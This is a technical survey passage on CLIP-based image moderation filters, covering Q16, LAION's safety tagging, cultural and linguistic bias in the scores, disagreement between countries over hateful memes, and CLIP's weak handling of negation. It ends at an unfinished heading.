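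Some safety measures now act before an image is finished. Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any filter on the output. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes such filtering for the versions of Stable Diffusion that the company develops alone, plus filters on prompts and outputs for its hosted services. The library also offers an extension that acts during image generation, which Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* describes as reducing violence and self-harm as well as nudity.

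Black Forest Labs combines several of these measures. Its model card for an open version, *FLUX.2 dev*, describes filtered training data and further training to suppress certain concepts. The company supplies separate filters for prompts and images, and its licence requires users to run filters or review the images by hand. According to *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the filters on its hosted services also cover hate, self-harm, and violence and gore.

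The same article reports that the further training cut the models' vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent. Those figures come from tests with sexual images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented, so they don't measure how well the models or filters handle gore. A developer who needs protection from violent images would have to test that separately.

The filters have also changed. The output check for an earlier Black Forest Labs model, FLUX.1 Kontext, is a component named PixtralContentFilter, which appears in the code change *Correct safety filter* by Apolinário. Pixtral is a vision-language model from the French company Mistral, so the name suggests that the filter runs a generative model on the image instead of comparing the image with stored CLIP vectors. Microsoft uses trained classifiers, and its *content filter severity levels* lists their categories as hate,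 sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. A developer who reads that page knows that the filter is meant to catch violence, even without knowing how the classifiers work.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents an open filter model with 3 billion parameters. The model takes a text or an image, together with a plain-language question such as whether the content promotes physical violence. The operator can add a definition of what counts as unsafe and an instruction about how strict to be. The model converts its scores for the answers "yes" and "no" into a probability, and, as with CLIP, someone still has to choose a threshold.

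A filter that explains its decisions can still make bad ones. In *Content filter is utterly broken*, a user of Mage-Flow, an open image model from Microsoft, complains that its filter rejected a prompt for a woman in a low-cut evening dress. The filter categorized the prompt as "sexual content" and gave a written reason that mentioned the neckline and the pose. The user thought the request was perfectly reasonable, but at least had a stated reason to dispute, unlike Boykis with her dolphins.

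## Q16: replacing the written description with one learned from examples

The developers of Stable Diffusion's safety checker had to describe every prohibited concept in words, and the checker let gore through because they hadn't listed it. Instead of using a list, Q16 converts two sentences into vectors and then adjusts the vectors using photographs that people have already judged.

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built Q16 to help people document image collections. A datasheet is a questionnaire about a dataset, and its question 16 asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or upset people who view it. Checking large collections by hand is impractical. The makers of RedCaps, a set of 12 million images, looked through 50,000 of them and found one with nudity. Q16 produces a shortlist of images for a person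 to review, and a second model captions them to help the reviewer. The researchers don't advise deleting images just because Q16 flagged them.

### Two handwritten sentences

Q16 began as a zero-shot filter. In *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision*, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) used CLIP to compare each image with "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative", and chose the better match. They also tried "moral" and "immoral", "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy", and "good behavior" and "bad behavior", but "positive" and "negative" worked best.

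To measure this, Schramowski and Kersting used the *Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), which has 2,941 photographs that people rated from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). They counted the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as offensive and the 712 above 3.5 as harmless.

The two sentences did about as well as image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, with a final layer fitted to all the SMID training images. But they did worse on positive photographs than on negative ones, so they raised false alarms. The SMID images closest to the "positive" sentence also suggested that it was badly chosen. People rarely caption a photograph of volunteers serving food as "something positive", so CLIP probably had few images to connect the phrase with. The phrase "white man" may have had the same problem in OpenAI's tests on faces.

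### Adjusting the two vectors

Instead of trying other sentences by hand, a developer can use prompt tuning, which replaces that search with training. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) applied it to language models by putting trainable vectors in front of the input and leaving the model unchanged. Q16 applies the idea after the text encoder. CLIP's text encoder converts the two sentences once, into $z_+$ and $z_-$, and training then changes these two vectors directly while both encoders stay frozen.

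The two vectors form a label set of two, and $p_k(x)$ is the softmax share of class $k$ (positive or negative) for an image $x$. Training reduces the average of $-\log p$ for the correct class over a batch $X$ of labelled images, where $c(x)$ is the class that the human ratings give:

$$L(z_+,z_-)=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\log p_{c(x)}(x)$$

The paper's formula leaves out the softmax's scale and has "arg max" where the correct operator must be "arg min". Suppose the raters approved of an image but the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.3. Training then pulls $z_+$ towards the image and pushes $z_-$ away from it, both with a strength proportional to the error of 0.7. If the probability is already 0.99, the vectors hardly move.

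With all vectors scaled to length 1, Q16 flags an image when $x\cdot(z_- - z_+)>0$. This is a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between the two vectors, so Q16 is very close to ordinary logistic regression on CLIP's embeddings. It differs by starting from two sentences, which should matter most when there are few labelled examples.

With a description learned from only about 60 labelled images, the standard-size CLIP models exceeded 90% accuracy. The results for the full training set of 1,506 images come from ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

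| Model | What the researchers fitted to SMID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Final layer | 78.4% |
| Same | Whole network | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the larger ImageNet | Final layer | 82.1% |
| Same | Whole network | 85.0% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder | Two vectors | 90.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Two vectors | 94.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Two vectors | 96.3% |

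The table is good evidence for CLIP's embeddings but weaker evidence for starting from sentences, because it has no row for an ordinary linear classifier on the same embeddings.

### How hard the test was

The 96.3% applies only to clear cases, because Schramowski and colleagues excluded the 1,267 photographs with average ratings between 2.5 and 3.5, 43% of SMID, from both training and testing. Most pictures on a real platform are morally neutral, and Q16 has to put each one in one class or the other.

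Violations are also much rarer on a platform than in SMID. The best model's precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.97 imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the positive photographs. If 1 in 100 images on a platform were inappropriate and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in eight would be correct. That may be acceptable if somebody reviews the flagged images, but not for automatic blocking. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski calls Q16 "rather conservative" and notes that it flags some unobjectionable images. Many researchers nevertheless use it to judge image safety automatically, according to *UnsafeBench* (2024).

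### Gas masks, guillotines and revolvers

Schramowski and colleagues used stricter training examples for their search of ImageNet, counting a photograph as negative only if its average rating was below 1.5. Q16 flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million images, or 3%. The most flagged categories were gas masks (797 images), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). An average ImageNet category has about 1,330 images, so Q16 probably flagged more than half of the gas masks. It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders.

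Gas masks protect people, and hardly any platform would ban pictures of them. A spider can't do anything immoral, so the learned vectors seem to respond to frightening or unpleasant things as well as to wrongdoing. The researchers write that most people would find the three objects morally questionable, but that the objects may be perfectly appropriate in a dataset for training an object classifier.

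The raters' question explains part of the mismatch. They judged whether a photograph portrays something immoral, not whether anyone should be allowed to show it. A newspaper may have good reason to print a photograph of a war crime, even though it portrays something deeply immoral. In OpenImages, another large collection, Q16 flagged a picture of American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, whose existing labels were "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face". Anyone documenting the collection would want to know about that picture, but whether to remove it is a separate decision. Many platforms also prohibit sexual photographs of consenting adults, in which many people see nothing immoral. Q16 flagged some nudity in ImageNet, but its developers recommend running a pornography detector alongside it.

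"Morally negative" covers far more than the safety checker's 17 concepts. Without anyone having to describe them, Q16 found swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms, a bloodstained bathtub and misogynistic images that an earlier manual survey had missed. Many of these were isolated pictures in ordinary categories such as "mailbag" and "drum". The researchers therefore suggest looking first at categories with only a few flagged images, since a category with hundreds may just contain an object that people associate with harm.

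Costumes are harder for Q16 to classify. Some of the "zombies" it flagged in OpenImages wore make-up, but often the scenes were real. *LAION-5B* (2022), which used Q16 to document a much larger collection of web images, warns that Q16 can also tag Halloween costumes, films, games and comics. Q16's training examples included no drawings, because Crone and colleagues had excluded cartoons and other non-photographic images from SMID.

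### What the learned vectors mean

Rando and colleagues could recover the words behind Stable Diffusion's checker because each stored vector was exactly the embedding of some phrase. That method wouldn't work on Q16 because, after training, there is no reason to expect any phrase to produce $z_-$, so even Q16's developers can't write down the text it stands for. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) loads the vectors from a file that contains only numbers.

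Looking up the nearest words is of limited help. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) presents CoOp, a related method that learns the words around a category's name instead of the finished embedding. Some of the nearest words fitted the task, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but together they made little sense.

Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) analyzed CoOp's results more carefully in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*. For 11 image datasets, they expressed each embedding before and after training as a weighted mixture of common caption words. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten after training. For satellite pictures of "annual crop land", words such as "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". Datasets whose mixtures changed more also tended to gain more accuracy, so the improvement may depend on moving away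 from readable meanings. Part of the change could come from the method, though, since similar words can replace one another in the mixture. A faithful mixture also took about 450 words, which is too many for a readable definition.

People can still inspect Q16 through examples. Schramowski and colleagues show the SMID photographs closest to each learned vector, and these look like reasonable instances of the two classes. But a moderator who wants to know whether Q16 would flag gas masks has to test it on pictures of gas masks.

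Prompt tuning also changes who sets the standard. The captions CLIP was trained on still shape the embeddings, but the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable now comes largely from SMID's 2,716 raters, as Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge. The raters were 1,812 crowd workers in the United States and 904 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. Crone and colleagues made sure that liberals, conservatives and moderates all rated every image. Agreement between individual moral ratings was only what the researchers call "fair", but averages of about 35 ratings per image were reliable.

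An average rating can be reliable and still hide disagreement among raters. If half of them rate a photograph 1 and half rate it 5, the average is 3, and the photograph is left out of the training data as neutral. Q16 therefore learns little from the images people disagree about most, which are often the ones a moderation policy has to settle. *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) also criticizes SMID's averages for erasing differences in moral interpretation.

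Condez and colleagues also reject the single scale from good to bad. Their model uses five moral dimensions, including care, fairness and respect for authority, which would in principle let an operator flag cruelty but not disrespect. Annotators found these dimensions hard to apply. Their agreement ranged from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

However, the method doesn't require SMID. If 60 labelled photographs are enough for a useful classifier, a platform could label a few hundred of its own under its own rules, and repeat the labelling when the rules change. For a platform with a settled policy, I expect the gain in accuracy to be worth the loss of readability, as long as someone keeps the labelled examples as a record of what the vectors are supposed to mean.

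### Two other ways to train on CLIP's embeddings

Ahmed, Hu and Sukthankar (2023), in *The Potential of Vision-Language Models for Content Moderation of Children’s Videos*, kept the descriptions fixed and trained a single added layer, called a projection layer, that transforms the image embedding before CLIP compares it with the text. They froze everything else. Their test has 1,875 ten-second cartoon clips, which annotators had labelled malicious or benign. Many of the malicious clips are junk that imitates educational videos, with frantic movement or scary characters but no explicit violence or obscenity.

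Rewording the description alone raised this model's zero-shot accuracy from 62% to 68.5%, mainly by mentioning that the pictures were cartoons. With the trained layer, the model reached 80.3%, compared with 77.9% for the best earlier system. Screaming and loud noise were among the features that marked a clip as malicious, so some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable for an image model.

The descriptions remain readable in this design, but they no longer tell a reader much about what counts as prohibited, because training moves the images relative to the words and "malicious" comes to mean whatever the annotators labelled malicious. Ahmed and colleagues think people struggle to say what makes a video inappropriate, and they plan to try learned prompts next.

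In *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network without labelled images. They used the CLIP embeddings of more than 13,000 texts that people had labelled as moral or immoral, such as "I punched my friend". They then applied the network to image embeddings, so that a photograph of a punch should be classified similarly to the sentence.

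The results depended heavily on the images and on the version of CLIP. The scores below are a form of F1 that gives more weight to recall.

| Test images | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own benchmark | 0.962 | 0.776 |
| Real-life violence | 0.807 | 0.645 |
| SMID | 0.591 | 0.552 |
| Sexual and non-sexual photographs of celebrities | 0.434 | 0.724 |
| Pornographic and sexualised images | 0.243 | 0.837 |

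The score of 0.962 is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark consists of 2,172 immoral images. Unless the researchers mixed in harmless ones, a model that flagged everything would have scored 1. The low score on pornography may arise because CLIP's cosine similarities are low even for well-matched images and captions, so a boundary drawn between texts can fall in an arbitrary place among images. The researchers instead attribute it to their training texts, which describe actions, while nude pictures often show none. That seems less likely because ViT-B/16 scored 0.837 on the same pictures after training on the same texts.

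Jeong and colleagues also asked 172 people to rate how immoral 100 images were on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately" immoral. The median was 3.14 for the pictures their model found in ImageNet and 2.82 for those found by the 2021 version of Q16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary photographs. With 100 images from four sources, the gap between the two models is too small to show which is better.

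## Whose language and culture the scores follow

Q16's line between acceptable and unacceptable images came largely from American and Australian raters. Scores based on a plain description depend only on what the model learned from its training captions. Outsiders can't read CLIP's captions, but they can check how it sorts images and text from the web. LAION, which provided Stable Diffusion's training images, used CLIP this way in 2021 to build LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs.

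### How LAION-400M used CLIP

LAION ran two separate checks. The first compared each image with its alt text, which a web page provides in case the image can't be displayed, and dropped the pair if their cosine similarity was below 0.3. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) say in *LAION-400M* that they chose this threshold by looking at examples.

The second check produced safety tags, and these did come from text descriptions. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) reports that CLIP compared each image with a list of category words, some harmless ("selfie", "illustration", "landscape") and some sexual ("porn", "sex"). An image got the tag "NSFW" if its two best matches were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. Because the list included harmless categories, this check needed no threshold, unlike Stable Diffusion's safety checker. LAION then deleted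 images tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if the caption mentioned children or CLIP matched the image with words about children.

LAION checked 3,456 pairs by hand and found twelve unsafe images. The tags caught four of them and flagged 73 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 5%, a recall of 33% and an F1 of about 0.09. With only twelve unsafe images in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The tags missed eight of the twelve even though Schuhmann describes the tagging as conservative, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. They were right for 97.7% of the pairs, less than the 99.7% that tagging nothing would have achieved. At the sample's rate, the whole collection would contain about 1.4 million unsafe images, but Schuhmann thought the errors didn't matter much because unsafe images made up less than 1% of it.

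For its next collection, LAION replaced the descriptions. *LAION-5B* describes using a classifier trained on CLIP embeddings to detect sexual content, and Q16 to detect other inappropriate images. The team still used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links to illegal content had got past the filters, and LAION withdrew the collection to fix it.

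### Audits of the tags and the cutoff

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tested the tags on pairs whose captions contained "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and things), "Nun" or "Latina". They checked the tags of the pairs that also had a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot" in the caption or web address.

| Word in caption | Pairs with a listed term | Tagged "NSFW" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "UNLIKELY" |
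|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 11,782 of 34,516 | 1% | 19% | 79% |
| Nun | 2,761 of 16,766 | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| Latina | 10,658 of 37,769 | 9% | 54% | 38% |

The results may mean that CLIP recognises South Asian pornography less well, but the word test is crude. It seems to have looked for strings of letters, in which case "hot" would also match "photo" and "hotel", and many of the supposed misses would be harmless pictures. The researchers found pornographic images when they searched the collection for these three words, so some misses are real, but the table can't show how many.

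The researchers also used CLIP to score two captions for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "A portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, and a caption calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. Only the second would have passed LAION's cutoff. The researchers attribute the difference to gender bias in CLIP. They may be right, but the second caption also mentions the smile and the orange suit, both visible in the picture. A fairer comparison would have changed only the word "astronaut".

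LAION later lowered the cutoff for English captions to 0.28. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its larger English successor. The share it flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.34%. The researchers suggest two possible causes, the lower cutoff and a larger share of poor-quality web pages.

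They also compared the captions with LAION's newer safety scores, which use only the image. About 6% of the images that LAION's classifier rated unsafe had a probably hateful caption, compared with 0.24% of those it rated safe. But far more images were rated safe, so on these figures they have more than half of the probably hateful captions. A platform that checks only the pictures in its users' posts would likewise miss hateful text posted with pictures it rates safe.

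### Which pairs pass a caption filter

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) did the fullest audit of caption filtering in *Who's in and who's out*. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, the raw web collection behind the research benchmark DataComp, and applied the benchmark's standard filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity (above 0.243 in this sample). They then compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

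Pass rates differed widely by language. English captions had the highest rate, at 48%, and made up 35.5% of a random sample. If 30% of the whole sample passed, only about 20% of the rest did, and English captions rose to more than half of those that passed. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest rates. One would expect this pattern from a model that OpenAI trained on English captions.

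Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. When the researchers looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank and sometimes disappeared. Language therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the difference between countries.

Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity words. The researchers also ran Amazon's face analysis software on about 11,000 images with a single face and found 42% more images of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. In a grouping by race based on CLIP's own embeddings, Asian faces had the lowest pass rate, followed by White, Latino and Black faces, so the results did not simply favour the majority.

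All these attributes are software estimates, and Hong and colleagues warn that a low pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP treats a group worse. Some kinds of websites may have worse alt text, in which case the filter should drop more of their pairs.

Caption filtering also did little for safety, because a pornographic picture with an accurate caption is a good match. Of 4,104 image-caption pairs from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as not safe for work, 25% passed the filter, compared with 30% of pairs overall.

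### From captions to prohibited descriptions

A caption filter compares each image with its own caption, so a low score can come from a careless caption or from a language that the text encoder handles badly. A moderation filter compares every image with the same description of prohibited content, so the large gap between English and other captions in DataComp doesn't apply to a filter that scores all images against the English words "graphic violence".

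Any weakness in the image encoder carries over to the filters that use it, but its effect depends on the kind of filter. Suppose CLIP gives photographs from some region low similarities with every text, including accurate ones. A caption filter would exclude these photographs from the collection, while a moderation filter would leave them online, including the violent ones. A group's pass rate alone doesn't show that this is happening. For example, the low rate for captions about gay people doesn't show whether a picture of two men kissing scores high or low against "sexual content".

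The filtered collections also shape later models, since developers trained many OpenCLIP models on LAION's data. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and counted how often each accompanied pictures of women rather than men in the training data. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias.

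In the same collection, Middle Eastern people appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected, and Black people 51% more often. A model trained on this collection might therefore place their faces closer to "criminal". But the analysis of race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

### Sexual objectification

Photographs of women are an obvious place to look for false alarms, since many filters target sexual content. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022), Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested nine models, eight of them from OpenAI. They collected non-sexual photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives, 20 of women and 20 of men for each profession. They compared each photograph's similarity to texts about sex with its similarity to texts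 about the profession.

The women's photographs were significantly closer to the texts about sex, relative to the men's, in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest difference was 1.2 standard deviations. But the measure subtracts a photograph's similarity to texts such as "doctor" from its similarity to the texts about sex, so a woman's photograph can get a high result just because it matches "doctor" poorly. A threshold filter for sexual content would produce extra false alarms only if the women's photographs matched the texts about sex better than the men's did.

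Another experiment used photographs of ten White women, each wearing either a black shirt or a black bra and showing various emotions. The models associated texts that named the emotion more strongly with the photographs of women in shirts. The effect was significant for anger in seven of the nine models and for sadness in five. A filter meant to detect abuse may therefore work less well if it uses a description that depends on expression, such as "a frightened woman", and the woman is partly undressed.

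The third result comes from image generators. VQGAN-CLIP repeatedly adjusts a picture to raise its CLIP similarity with the prompt, so its pictures show what CLIP scores highly. When the prompts described girls by age, an automatic classifier rated up to 73% of its pictures as sexualised or pornographic. The figure was up to 42% for Stable Diffusion, which uses only CLIP's text encoder. For boys, it never exceeded 9%. The classifier could share the bias, but the researchers confirmed the pattern by checking some of the VQGAN-CLIP pictures by hand.

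More data of the same kind is unlikely to help. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the traits that CLIP models associate with people's faces. The larger a model's training set, the more its biases resembled human biases.

### Images that the encoder has learned poorly

When a filter works worse for one culture than another, there are three likely causes, each needing a different remedy. The image encoder may have learned too little from that culture's pictures, the description may have lost some of its meaning in translation, or people from that culture may disagree with the operator about what to prohibit.

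Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, studied the first cause by training SigLIP models on three versions of the same web collection. The first contained only pairs with English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third was the second with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion pairs and repeated each run three times. They tested the models only with English labels, so poorly translated labels can't explain the differences.

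| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model confused Tehran's Milad Tower with the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral with a basilica in Montreal. But it did best on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries. A high ImageNet score can therefore hide poor results on pictures from elsewhere, just as it can hide bias.

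Household income affected accuracy more than the training data did. On household items, the English-only model was right for 29.9% of the pictures from homes with a monthly income under $200, and for 62.4% of those from the richest group. Training on global data with translated captions reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the test's labels came from ImageNet, and a stove in a poor household may look nothing like the stoves in ImageNet.

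Landmarks and stoves are not prohibited content, but a filter for weapons or extremist symbols also has to recognise objects that look different from place to place, and an encoder that has seen few of them is likely to miss some. Pouget and colleagues recommend training on global data first and then briefly on English data. This matched or beat English-only training on the Western tests and kept most of the benefit of global data on the others. Training on English data first and global data later did not work as well.

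An operator who can't retrain the encoder can label some local images and fit a learned prompt or a small classifier to the embeddings. This works only if the embeddings separate the relevant images. If the encoder gives a local extremist emblem and a football badge nearly the same vector, no description or set of weights will separate them.

Global data also does not fix sexual objectification or crime stereotypes. Pouget and colleagues treat those as a separate problem, and a worldwide collection of captions may well contain additional stereotypes.

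### The same category in another language

Translating a description changes the scores, as any rewording does. An image filter can often avoid this problem because the operator needs only one description and can write it in English, whatever language the users speak. An English description fails when the category has no good English name, as with a local slur, or when the violation is in text within the image.

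An operator who switches to a multilingual encoder may also have to change the threshold. LAION-5B kept English image-text pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28, measured with OpenAI's CLIP, and other pairs with at least 0.26, measured with a multilingual version. That difference of 0.02 is half the difference between the lowest and highest of Stable Diffusion's 17 thresholds for prohibited concepts. If similarities are lower with the multilingual encoder, an operator who keeps the English threshold will miss more violations.

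A test of translation alone would score the same labelled images against "graphic violence" and its equivalents in other languages, and compare recall at a single threshold. The closest evidence on a harm category comes from testing generative models on hateful memes. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the text of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers checked the translations. They asked models, in English, whether each version was hate speech.

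OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with American annotators on 75.8% of the English memes, 74.7% of the Spanish, 71.3% of the Mandarin and 69.7% of the Hindi. The accuracy of an open model, LLaVA OneVision, fell much further, from 71.2% in English to 58.2% in Hindi and 55.7% in Mandarin. When the researchers also typed the meme's words into the prompt, its accuracy rose to about 64% in Hindi and 65% in Mandarin, so much of its difficulty was in reading the text in the image. A platform can reduce these errors by extracting the text with separate software and checking it as text, but a better translation of the rule wouldn't help.

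Translating the prompt into Hindi improved the results of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL on the Hindi memes by 5 to 6.5 points, whether they were compared with German, Mexican, Indian or Chinese verdicts. Translating it into German made hardly any difference on the German memes. The Hindi prompts seem to have helped the model with the task in general, without moving it towards Indian views in particular.

*MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* (Bueno, Hirlimann and Kasneci, 2026), an entry in a more recent competition on homophobic and transphobic memes, replaced the single question with several narrow ones. A newer Qwen model answered questions such as whom the meme targets and whether it is ironic, and the system used the answers to reach a verdict. This worked better than asking the model directly, with the largest gains in Chinese and Hindi. The system came first in English, second in Chinese and third in Hindi.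 A contrastive filter could also use several descriptions, but each would give only a similarity score, which is a poor way to detect irony.

### Countries that disagree about the same meme

Even with a perfect encoder and a perfect translation, someone has to decide what counts as a violation. Bui and colleagues had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judge the 300 memes, giving them the memes and a definition of hate speech in their own language. At least five people from each country judged every meme, and the majority decided that country's verdict.

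The Americans called 51% of the memes hate speech and the Chinese 63%. On average, two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, on 78%, and the United States and India least often, on 67%. The Americans and the Chinese agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people. One meme joked about arriving in Cologne just in time for New Year, and only the Germans considered it hateful. After the mass sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015, the city became a symbol in Germany's dispute over refugees.

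When the researchers formed random groups of five from all the annotators, two such groups agreed on 79% of the memes, so ordinary differences between individuals would account for most of the average disagreement between countries. But the 67% agreement between the United States and India is much too low to be chance.

The researchers asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain why the verdicts on some memes differed. About 85% of the explanations were cultural, such as different norms or unfamiliar stereotypes, 10% concerned ambiguity and only 5% concerned language errors. The cultural share is probably too high, because people asked why two countries disagree tend to look for cultural reasons. The low share of language errors is more convincing, since these annotators were bilingual and could compare the versions.

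These figures put a limit on any filter that gives each meme a single verdict worldwide. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes, four agreed on 30%, and the remaining 26% split three to two. A filter that sided with the majority every time would match the countries' verdicts on average in

$$0.44\times 1+0.30\times\tfrac{4}{5}+0.26\times\tfrac{3}{5}\approx 84\%$$

of cases. No single-verdict filter can do better on these memes, whatever its encoder. A filter that matched the American verdicts perfectly would be wrong on a third of the memes by Indian standards.

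In 42 of the study's 50 combinations of model, language and input, the model agreed most with the American annotators. GPT-4o agreed with them on 75.8% of the English memes and with the Indian annotators on 63.1%. Naming the country in the prompt didn't help, and on the English memes it lowered GPT-4o's agreement with every country by 1 to 4 points. The study tested generative models from 2024, so its figures don't measure how far a CLIP filter would lean towards American verdicts.

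An operator who wants a contrastive model to give different verdicts in different countries has to add those differences. The operator could collect ratings in each country and fit a separate learned prompt to each set. Q16's developers fitted a learned prompt this way, but to a single set of ratings. The operator would still have to decide which country's version applies when someone in Germany posts a meme that people in India can see.

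## Rules containing "not", "unless" and "who does what to whom"

Many content rules depend on exceptions or on relations between people. A platform may ban nudity except in medical pictures, or ban pictures that celebrate attacks on civilians. "A soldier shooting a civilian" and "a civilian shooting a soldier" contain the same words, so a filter for attacks on civilians has to account for word order. CLIP's text encoder returns a vector for any such phrase, but the vector may not reflect the exception or the order.

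In a hypothetical example, "unless" has no effect on the encoder, which represents "nudity, unless medical" as an equal mixture of the vectors for "nudity" and "medical".

| | Pornographic picture | Photograph of a breast examination |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity with "nudity" | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Similarity with "medical" | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Similarity with the mixture | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The last row assumes that the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.24, the filter classifies both pictures correctly when the description is just "nudity". Adding the exception reverses both results, so the filter flags the medical photograph and lets the pornographic one through.

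### How CLIP scores captions with "no" and "not"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark that tests how contrastive models handle negation. It has two kinds of task and 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and chest X-rays.

In the retrieval task, the model has to find the image that matches a query such as "a beach with no people". The score is the share of queries for which that image ranks in the top five. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, CLIP scored 54.8% with ordinary captions and 48.0% when the captions also mentioned something absent. The drop is small, probably because the rest of the caption usually identifies the photograph. A harder set has pairs of generated images that differ only in whether one object is present. On this set, the score fell by 23 points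 for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with shuffled words.

In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the right caption for an image out of four. The right caption may affirm something ("This image includes A"), deny something ("This image does not include B") or do both. CLIP got 39.2% of these questions right on COCO, the best result in the main comparison, although random guessing would get 25%. Its accuracy varied greatly with the type of caption. On VOC2007, another collection of photographs, CLIP got 82% right when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports a similar gap for CLIP on NegBench, 69% against 7%.

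A score of 3% is so far below chance that the errors must be systematic. For a photograph with a dog and no cat, the right caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". A model that overlooks "not" will choose the caption about the dog, because the photograph shows a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose captions that denied something visible, and they call this affirmation bias.

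Accuracy did not improve when model size increased from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and SigLIP, which uses a different training loss, did not beat CLIP. Two medical models scored 16 and 33 points lower on X-rays when they had to choose between the presence and absence of a single condition instead of between two lung conditions.

These results suggest that "no nudity" would be a poor harmless label to set against "nudity", because a nude picture would match both.

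Some information about negation does reach CLIP's text embedding, though. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) had CLIP choose between captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". It was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then copied internal values from the encoder's run on the negated caption into its run on the other caption, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the score. In the cases CLIP got right, the effect of "no" stayed at the word's own position in the early layers and, from the fourth layer, moved to the end of the sentence, where the encoder reads its final embedding.

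*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that CLIP's text embeddings encode negation but don't activate it strongly enough. The paper identifies a direction in the text encoder that corresponds to negation, and shifting the encoder's internal values along it improved the results without retraining. It also criticises the usual measures of negation as unreliable, so small differences between scores may not mean much.

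### Training on negated captions

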